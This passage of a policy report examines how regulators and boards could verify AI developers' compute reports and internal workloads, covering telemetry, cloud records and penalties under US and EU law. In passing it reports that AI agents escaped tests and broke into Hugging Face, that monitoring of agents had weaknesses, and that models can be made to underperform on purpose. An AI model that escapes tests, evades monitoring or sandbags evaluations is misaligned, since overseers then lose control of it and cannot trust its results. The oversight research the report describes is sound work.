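A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from how well the model performs. A language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase its size, training data and compute, and those errors predict its scores on other tests. If a developer declares 0.9 × 10^25 operations for a model that performs like others trained with ten times as much compute, the regulator has grounds to ask why.

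Erben and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from test scores to spot-check models that developers have placed well below the threshold. The estimate would be rough, since better training methods also raise scores and developers can make a model score badly on purpose. The bigger obstacle for internal workloads is that the regulator can't test a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. Test scores also don't show how much those staff use a model.

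### Common rules for counting

Honest developers can also report different totals because they follow different rules. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was above the European threshold under the Commission's rules and below it under the advice of Erben and colleagues. If developers could choose between these rules, they could report the lower figure without lying.

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for closing gaps of this kind. The EU's rules already follow some of them.

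| Principle | Reason | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on developing the model | Stops developers moving work into uncounted activities | Leave out failed experiments and auxiliary models |
| Leave out open resources that others provide free | Their compute is often unknown, and anyone can use them | Leave out the making of publicly accessible synthetic data |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Avoids discouraging safety work | Leave out evaluations and red-team tests |
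| Allow reasonable estimates | Exact figures are not always available | Allow a 30% error |
| Require an itemised report that others can audit | Makes developers justify estimates and exemptions | Require the method and assumptions, but not a full list of jobs |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Each can catch what the other misses | Set a threshold for compute only |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | Keeps up with new techniques | Require updates when necessary, with no fixed schedule |

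The first principle affects the total most. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 had learned. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum's counting method, which trade associations had recommended to BIS, because it lets developers leave out discarded branches of a project and calculations they had to repeat.

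The second principle has one exception. If a developer has recently released part of its own work openly, for example within the previous six months, regulators may still want to count it. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting it.

Common standards reduce gaming mainly by taking away developers' choice of what to count. If every developer has to count the compute used to generate training data, for example, none of them can lower its total by calling that work something else. A regulator can also compare itemised reports and question a developer that exempts far more than its competitors. The written justification for each exemption gives an auditor a specific claim to check.

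A separate cost threshold adds a check based on different evidence. A developer that buys answers from another company's model to use as training data may not know how many operations it took to generate them, but it has an invoice. However, Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard way to decide which costs count, and that the cost of an operation falls every year, so a cost threshold would need adjusting more often than a compute threshold.

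The exemption for safety work is the weak point for internal workloads, because an insider could describe a private project as a safety test. Casper and colleagues would require a rigorous justification that the activity reduces risk without making the model more capable. That should deter careless labelling, but it depends on an auditor who checks what the work actually was. Counting rules also can't help with a job that never appears in the developer's records.

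### Records kept by cloud companies

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company has its own evidence of what the developer used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that cloud companies already keep much of the information a regulator would want. They bill customers by the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and customers would find these records very hard to alter. Cloud companies also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their machines working, and some record how busy each chip is.

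In the example of the 33-day run, billing records would show that 16,000 chips could have performed at most 4.6 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, but not whether the developer used 0.9 or 1.8 × 10^25. Records of how busy the chips were could settle that by showing whether utilisation was nearer 20% or 40%. Even so, a customer's total is only an upper limit on the size of any one job, since the chips may have done other work in the same period.

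The cloud company has to classify jobs to divide that total between them. Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise because they use many thousands of chips at a fairly steady rate, with heavy traffic between the chips and little to the internet. Finer distinctions are harder. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy on a research dataset, but they warn that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead a company to report an innocent customer.

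The cloud company generally can't see a customer's code, data or model. Its records might show that a developer trained something on 8,000 chips one night, but not whether the job was an ordinary experiment or an attempt to give the developer's best model a hidden loyalty. The records would be useful mainly for checking the developer's own list of jobs. If the list had no large job that night, somebody would need to explain the discrepancy.

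All of this depends on the developer not owning the data centre. Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own, so the cloud records for their internal work come from another department of the same company. Heim and colleagues want record-keeping duties to cover these in-house providers, so that a developer cannot escape them by calling its computing internal. Even then, the records would not be independent of the developer. Close partnerships between cloud companies and developers raise a milder version of the problem, because a cloud company may be reluctant to report a developer whose success it depends on.

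A European regulator would also have trouble obtaining the records. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the regulator would need foreign governments to cooperate or would have to enforce EU law abroad. As an alternative, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. Honest developers might welcome this, but a dishonest one would decline, and because the scheme is voluntary, its refusal would not prove that it had misreported.

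If a developer rents computing power from several cloud companies, each company sees only part of the developer's work. Regulators would have to combine the companies' records. Heim and colleagues recommend that each company record both the total computing power a customer uses and the rate at which the customer uses it. A high rate can prompt questions even when the total at one company is below the threshold.

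### Looking for undeclared runs

A regulator looking for an undeclared run can start by finding out who has enough chips for one. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, much as banks identify account holders to prevent money laundering. The regulator would learn who owns each customer and what it wants the chips for. The American plan for foreign cloud customers was a basic version of this.

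These checks work well for finding a developer that the regulator has never heard of, or the real owner behind a shell company. They add little for a prominent developer, whose access to large clusters is already well known. They would help detect internal misuse only if the people involved moved the work to rented machines outside the company.

A map of large clusters would also cover developers that own their chips. Erben and colleagues suggest compiling it from company announcements, compulsory reports like those in the 2023 American order, and chipmakers' records of large sales. Satellite images and energy data could reveal clusters missing from the map, although Erben and colleagues would keep intrusive monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud. Mapping is manageable because few companies own clusters large enough for such runs.

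But a map shows how much computing capacity exists, not how it is used. For example, Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. If they all worked on one job at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours, or roughly 440 times a year. A regulator that knows Meta has the chips can infer that an undeclared run is possible on any day of the year, but it could have guessed that without knowing.

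Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden clusters and undeclared work on clusters the regulator knows about as separate problems. Maps and sales records help a regulator find hidden clusters. Internal misuse at a large developer is much more likely to happen on a known cluster, among thousands of legitimate jobs, and finding it requires records of what the chips did.

The developer's own monitoring may not supply a reliable record. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, starting in July 2026, and found several new weaknesses.

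Employees may know about work that the records omit. They can expose both understated and undeclared runs, and the regulator needs no new technology to hear from them. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues leave open whether developers' staff need more protection. Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff, because inconsistent answers might reveal a violation.

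How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to those responsible. A fine-tuning job that takes one night may have only two or three witnesses, all of them involved. A colleague who can see the list of jobs might still notice an entry that makes no sense, so giving more employees access to the records would make whistleblowing more effective.

### Measuring what the chips do

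The most complete answer would be for chips to log their own work in records the developer cannot alter. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate for each job stating which code and data produced which model. A regulator could then check that no certificates were missing. Confidential computing would let the regulator run tests on the model or data without seeing them.

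Parts of this already exist. Chipmakers sell chips with versions of both features, developers have released open-source software for a limited kind of certificate, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Logging everything a large cluster does is still only a proposal, and Erben and colleagues say the technology for end-to-end checks is not available yet.

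Security is the main obstacle. Researchers have repeatedly broken hardware security features, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified security module made by Intel. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Several experiments in 2026 had the more modest aim of recognising a type of work from its physical effects. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine chip models, they distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. A cloud company could use this method to check on its customers. A developer with its own data centre controls the software that takes the readings, so the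 result would hold there only if the hardware stopped the developer from changing the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assumed this protection but did not build it.

Current chips provide few readings that an outsider can trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tested whether the timing of calculations and the response of memory could show how heavily a chip was being used, and found that they revealed meaningful patterns. Such measurements could complement secure logs, but they are far from identifying a particular job.

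A regulator can avoid relying on the developer's software by measuring the hardware from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. In tests with 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The regulator would own the probe but would need physical access to the data centre and probably a continuous presence there.

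*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) came closer to checking a report. Kimpson recorded the electrical pattern of the work an operator had declared, then looked for departures from it. On one H200 GPU, the method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It needs reliable recordings of the declared work, because incomplete ones cause constant false alarms and corrupt ones can hide training without any warning.

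Nobody has shown that this works on a whole cluster. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 produced false alarms at the same rate, the regulator would receive about 11,000 an hour. It would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, so it might detect a large undeclared job but miss a small one.

A single meter for the whole building would be simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to recognise training by the regular rise and fall in power as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

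Most of these experiments test whether a chip is training a model, which suits an agreement that bans training at a particular site. But a developer's research cluster trains models every day, so an unauthorised fine-tuning job there would look like any other training job. An executive's private use of an unreleased model would look much like anyone else's inference. Kimpson's comparison with declared work is the most promising for internal workloads, but his test permitted only inference and idle time. A developer would have to declare hundreds of different jobs, many of them new each week.

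To check whether a job's description is true, Baker and colleagues propose that a regulator re-run randomly chosen parts of declared jobs on chips it trusts and check whether the results match. If an insider had recorded a private fine-tuning job as an evaluation, the declared code would not reproduce the original results. The regulator would need secure access to the developer's models and data, and researchers have yet to find reliable ways to detect faked results.

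Random checks would also miss most isolated cases. If an auditor re-ran a random 1% of recorded jobs, a single falsely described job would have a 99% chance of being missed. The auditor is more likely to find it with a reason to pick a particular job, such as an employee's complaint or a night when the cloud company's records and the developer's list disagree.

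## What happens when a developer fails to report or reports falsely?

A developer that ignored the US government's January 2024 survey risked a fine of $10,000, and the people responsible risked up to a year in prison. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for misleading it about training compute. Neither the US government nor the Commission is known to have punished anyone over a compute report, and the Commission has not mentioned compute in describing its first formal requests under the AI Act.

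### The American penalties

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, under which BIS sent the survey, has its own penalty. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, anyone who wilfully fails to comply with the section, or with a rule or order under it, can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992 and hasn't changed it since. A general sentencing law sets higher default fines for federal crimes, which probably raises the limit for a company to $200,000, but even that is tiny compared with the cost of a large training run.

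Lying carries a heavier penalty than failing to report. A separate federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly give an agency false information that matters to its work. In a typical survey, an authorised official also certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Both crimes depend on what somebody knew. If an executive had kept a private training job out of the company's records, an official who signed the report without knowing about the job would have committed no crime. Prosecutors would have had to identify the executive and prove intent, and the report would have contained no leads.

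BIS could also seek an answer without prosecuting the developer. Its regulations treat an answer as inadequate if it gives only a total where the survey asked for specific figures, so a developer asked for the capacity of each of its four clusters could not have reported only their combined capacity. Asking for more time did not suspend the deadline, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer or supplier was no excuse. BIS could return an inadequate answer, then issue a subpoena, which the government could ask a federal court to enforce. A company that disobeyed the court would be in contempt and could face fines that grew every day, which were probably a greater threat to a large developer than the $10,000 fine.

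BIS could in principle have used its inspection power under section 705 to check a developer's report against the job logs in the developer's data centre. It would first have had to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already had adequate data.

The quarterly rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register added no new penalty and fitted awkwardly with the existing procedure. BIS's regulations provide for a subpoena when somebody doesn't properly answer a survey or other request, but a company that never sent its first quarterly notice wouldn't have been sent any questions. The Act's criminal penalty would still have applied, because it covers any rule made under section 705, but BIS would have needed another way to learn that the company had something to report. BIS could also exempt companies less than a year old. That would be a strange gap in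 a rule about AI, since a well-funded start-up can rent a large cluster in its first months.

The Commerce Department announced no subpoena, lawsuit or prosecution over the survey before Trump revoked the order, and officials said that companies had reported. The department could have warned a company privately without leaving a public record, but a court case would usually have left one. Under the Act, the government can still prosecute a violation after the rule or order behind it has ended. With the usual five-year limit on federal prosecutions, a company that wilfully ignored the survey in early 2024 could in theory be prosecuted until 2029.

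### Penalties in California and New York

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

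The documents that SB 53 requires developers to send include summaries of risk from internal use. A company that had to send four summaries in a year and sent none could therefore face up to $4 million in penalties. The law doesn't require developers to report their computing power, so it sets no penalty for failing to do so.

A developer is also liable under SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework. If it promised in the framework to log every internal job above a certain size, the attorney general could sue if it failed to do so. A developer can avoid that risk by promising less, so the provision is useful mainly against developers that have already made specific commitments.

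Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the state's attorney general will be able to sue developers over missing reports and false statements. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, so the state could prove it without showing that any report was missing or false.

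### What the European Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may, as a first step, request a general-purpose model developer's technical file and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess its compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains fully responsible for the answer.

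The Commission could ask for the records behind the training compute figure in the file, such as the number of chips and how busy they were. It has no general right to ask what a company's other chips were doing, so a question about internal workloads would have to relate to a duty under the Act. The duty to assess systemic risks would support a fairly wide range of questions, if the Act covers the model.

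The AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the EU AI Act if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. An evaluation could suggest that a model had used more compute than its developer declared, but it would reveal much less about a job unrelated to that model.

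*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has identified, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. A company might therefore be legally required to keep records of its internal jobs, even though the Act itself doesn't require such records.

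Withdrawal from the market is a severe threat to a company that sells a model in Europe, but there is nothing to withdraw if only the company's own staff use the model.

### Is the maximum fine 1% or 3%?

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether the developer breaches its duties under the AI Act, ignores a request for information, gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a corrective measure.

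A developer of a general-purpose model answers to the Commission, so Article 101 applies, and it has no lower tier for failures to supply information. Some accounts give a lower figure, such as the 1% of turnover or €7.5 million in Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). That figure appears to come from Article 99(5). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that Article 99(5) applies to misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale.

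For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while the mistaken 1% figure would make it €200 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million is higher than the percentage-based maximum, so a young developer with large clusters and few customers could face a fine bigger than its annual revenue.

The table shows each maximum penalty and how long the €20 billion company would take to earn that amount, treating a dollar as equal to a euro.

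| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | 16 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes |
| RAISE Act, after a first violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act | €600 million for this company | 11 days |

If the general sentencing law does raise the American limit to $200,000, the company would need a little over five minutes to take in that amount. The American statute is harsher in one respect, because it allows prison sentences for individuals. Article 101 provides only for fines on companies, so if an executive falsified a report, the company would pay the fine.

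The Commission also has less to prove, because negligence is enough under Article 101, whereas the American statute requires a wilful failure. Suppose an employee labels a private training job as an evaluation, and the company leaves it out of the training total it gives the Commission. Even if the company's managers knew nothing about the job, the Commission could argue that they were negligent if they had no way to check what their staff ran. The negligence standard is probably the Act's most useful feature for internal workloads, because it gives honest managers a financial reason to want reliable records. It would help only where the omission made an answer wrong, and leaving out a small job would usually keep the total within the 30% error the Commission allows.

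The fine for a first offence would probably be well below the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty" payments, which in other areas of EU law build up until a company complies, but the paragraph granting the Commission its power authorises only fines.

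### Access as deep as the staff's own

The main articles leave open how much access a developer must give. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles much of this. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

To evaluate a model, the Commission can now demand its weights, its source code, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. They can have every level of access that the developer gives its employees, and more if the evaluation requires it. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. These powers would let evaluators examine the version that staff use, without the public version's filters, if the Act covers that version.

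Access to infrastructure comes closest to what compute accounting requires, but it covers only the machines that host the model under evaluation and would exclude a research cluster that has never run the model. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not use a test of one model to search every data centre the company owns.

The regulation also anticipates that developers may share information with the Commission "in real or near real-time", and lets the Commission define how and for how long. It doesn't create a new duty to share information this way, but if the Commission asked for continuous readings from a developer's chips, it would already have a procedure for receiving them.

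In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It could then stop a developer from putting a model on the market. A missing compute figure alone would hardly meet that test, though it might if the developer was also hiding a dangerous capability.

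Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years begin when it stops, so they may not have begun for a developer that still hasn't sent a required notice. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the period, but the total can't exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

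If a developer submits a false training total on 1 October 2026 and the Commission does nothing, the Commission loses the power to fine the developer for that answer in October 2031. If it requests the underlying records in September 2031, it has until September 2036, just short of the ten-year limit. This long period suits compute reports because a former employee may reveal a false one years after the model has gone out of use.

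### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR noted the next day that the AI Office still preferred to begin with informal discussions with developers ("technical compliance dialogues") and to use its formal powers if those failed.

The formal requests nevertheless came quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, found them less simple than the title suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks. (Mills dates the requests to 1 September, but the press had covered them by 26 August.)

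Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects of the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protected their models, both online and physically, from theft by people or AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators received, what developers did with the evaluators' safety advice, and how developers monitored the use of models after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules.

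Virkkunen did not mention training compute, chips or use by a developer's own staff. The Commission has not published the full text of the requests, which may have included questions on these subjects. But the monitoring she described concerned publicly available models, not internal workloads. A developer could probably have answered everything on her list without saying how many chips it had.

She would not name the companies. She said not every developer had received the security questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had been asked. The companies' replies are not public either.

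According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This resembles EU competition law, where a company can decline a "simple request" without penalty but may be fined for answering it falsely. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so the second request seems to reflect how the Commission intends to proceed.

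The Commission became more forceful as more incidents involving AI agents came to light. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", according to Bot Mutiny.

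*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern work inside the companies, but they start from incidents that had already reached the outside world.

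*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The cases would concern agents that escaped from tests. A fine would show developers how seriously the Commission treats safety failures, but not how it would treat a false compute figure.

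### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Three months before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the AI Office was badly under-resourced. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk was small, and few independent experts were qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The version of the Omnibus then under negotiation would also have made the office responsible for many AI products built on those models.

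He compared the office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. Judging by that record, finishing a case against a frontier developer by the end of 2027 would be fast for a small AI Office.

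The Commission has publicly responded to doubts about enforcement by pointing to its powers. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", which is true but doesn't address how many staff the office has to use those powers. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can bring in outside experts for evaluations. Outside experts only partly solve the staffing problem, because many of the people who know these models best have worked with the companies that make them. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with other developers, over at least the previous year.

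Staff numbers matter especially for compute reports, because a false figure can look ordinary until somebody checks it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties in the Act rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute use.

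For now, the AI Office may learn more from people inside the companies than from its own checks. Mätzler reports that the office has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints. An employee who noticed an unexplained training job could use the whistleblower channel to tell the office which records to request.

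## Should internal workloads be reported to the regulator, the board or both?

The 2023 American order and the EU's AI Act both send compute reports to the state, but neither requires developers to give directors the same figures. They are therefore direct evidence about reporting to regulators but only indirect evidence about reporting to boards. The evidence about boards comes from company law, voluntary codes and one well-known clash between directors and a chief executive. It suggests that each recipient would catch misuse that the other would miss, so developers should probably report internal workloads to both, with different levels of detail.

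| | Regulator | Board of directors |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Can demand records and seek penalties for false answers, within the limits of its statute | Can order executives to produce any company record, but depends on staff to comply |
| Independence from executives | Executives can lobby it but can't dismiss it | The chief executive often sits on the board and helps choose its members |
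| Technical skill | Can hire specialists, in competition with developers | Few directors can interpret a list of computing jobs, though they can hire advisers |
| Detail and speed | Usually summaries, weeks or months late | Could see every job within a day |
| Confidentiality | Holds several companies' secrets in one place | Secrets stay in the company |
| Ability to stop a project | BIS had none under the reporting rule; the European Commission has some, if the AI Act covers the model | Can order a halt the same day and dismiss the chief executive |
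| Durability | Lasts until a government repeals the duty or stops enforcing it | Lasts until the board changes its policy or shareholders change the board |

The more important recipient depends on who is misusing the chips. If a researcher is running a private project, the directors and the chief executive both want to stop it, and a quick internal report is enough. If the chief executive is running it, the board's better access may not help much, because the directors get most of their information from the chief executive.

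### What a regulator adds

A regulator can ask a cloud company or a chipmaker for records to check a developer's account, while a board can usually demand records only from its own company. The regulator also acts for the public, whereas directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider other people's interests.

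Voluntary board oversight is likely to be weakest at the companies that most need it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a November 2026 essay. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection could put the public at risk (reported by Stanton, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

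A duty to report to a regulator can also end in a day, as the American one did when President Trump revoked the 2023 order. Boards could still have asked for the same figures, so internal reports could have continued without the official ones.

Collecting the reports in one place creates a security problem. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A full workload record would be more sensitive than anything BIS planned to collect quarterly, because it would show which research ideas a developer had tried, how much it had spent on each, and which it had dropped. An intruder who copied the records of five developers would learn a great deal about the industry's research.

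The state may also want the capability for itself. BIS wrote that the government had to be ready to act so that American companies' models were "available to the defense industrial base", meaning the companies that supply the armed forces. BIS also runs the system through which the government can make companies fill defence orders before other orders. BIS, which would have learned about a powerful unreleased model, therefore had a reason to want it used and some power over the company that had it.

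Equipping the armed forces is a legitimate aim, and BIS stated it openly. But officials who learned of an executive's secret project from a report would also learn what the model could do and who controlled it. If those officials served a president who wanted to use AI against political opponents, that information could help them take over the project. On its own, a regulator that answers to the president is a poor safeguard against that kind of misuse.

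The power to stop a project carries a similar risk. ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI, says the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, officials could use what they learn from a workload report to pressure a company without explaining why. Congress could reduce this risk by sending reports to an agency that neither buys nor promotes AI, limiting how the agency may use them, and letting a congressional committee inspect them. These limits would also make it harder for the agency to act quickly on an alarming report.

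### What directors can demand

Anthropic, OpenAI and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines most of their directors' rights and duties. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job of director. A director can do this without majority support from the board, and can ask the Court of Chancery to order the company to comply.

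This right is useful when executives have most of the board on their side. A single director who had heard about an unexplained training run could ask for the records of who ordered it. The company might argue that raw computer logs are not "books and records". Even a fast court case takes weeks, while the private training job in the earlier examples takes seven hours, so Section 220 would help a director investigate such a job but not stop it. A board can avoid the delay by arranging in advance for a committee to receive the records routinely.

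Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery held that they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. They are liable if they completely fail to set one up, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Poor judgement is not enough, so shareholders rarely win these cases.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit over the board's oversight of food safety at Blue Bell Creameries to proceed. Listeria in the company's ice cream had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes didn't mention them. The court let the case continue because food safety was critical to a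 company that made only ice cream.

By analogy, the board of a company that makes frontier models should have some regular way to learn about the models' dangers. Courts give directors wide discretion over the design of a reporting system, so a quarterly safety briefing with no workload record or other computing figures might well be enough. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them. This is sensible for most business decisions, but it lets directors meet their legal duty by trusting the executives whom a workload record is supposed to check.

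A detailed record could increase directors' legal risk. If the record contains an obvious warning and the committee does nothing, shareholders have better evidence against them than if the committee had never seen it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise directors to ask for less detail. Directors would not have that option if the law required them to receive the detailed record.

Shareholders can normally replace directors, which limits a board's independence where one person controls the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the voting power at Meta and is also its chief executive and chairman. Directors there could examine a workload record, but they would know that he could replace them if they acted on it against his wishes.

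### What the European code and the White House accord ask of boards

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is more specific than Delaware law about who does what. A developer of a model with systemic risk that signs the code must assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
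| Managing the risk | Senior executives and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring those managers | A chief risk officer, for example |
| Checking that the process works and telling the overseers | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. The code doesn't require the committee or the auditors to see a list of computing jobs, but an auditor who asked for one would have a good argument that the work required it. Developers that sign the code also send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. The code is therefore the closest existing precedent for reporting to both a board and a regulator, although it covers risk management, not computing power.

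The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 has a similar structure. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for an independent board committee that receives reports from the teams running a company's safety controls and from its internal and external auditors. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problems these teams and auditors find. Direct reports from auditors give directors a source of information other than the chief executive.

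The controls cover what models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems. Mascellino's account mentions no control on executives who misuse an obedient model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in strict standards for them, but the question is fair because a company that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

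### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is the best-known test of a developer's board. In November 2023, a nonprofit with six directors controlled the company. Altman was the chief executive and a director, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board. On 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In its announcement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

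OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman and did so in a day, but it couldn't make the decision last. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

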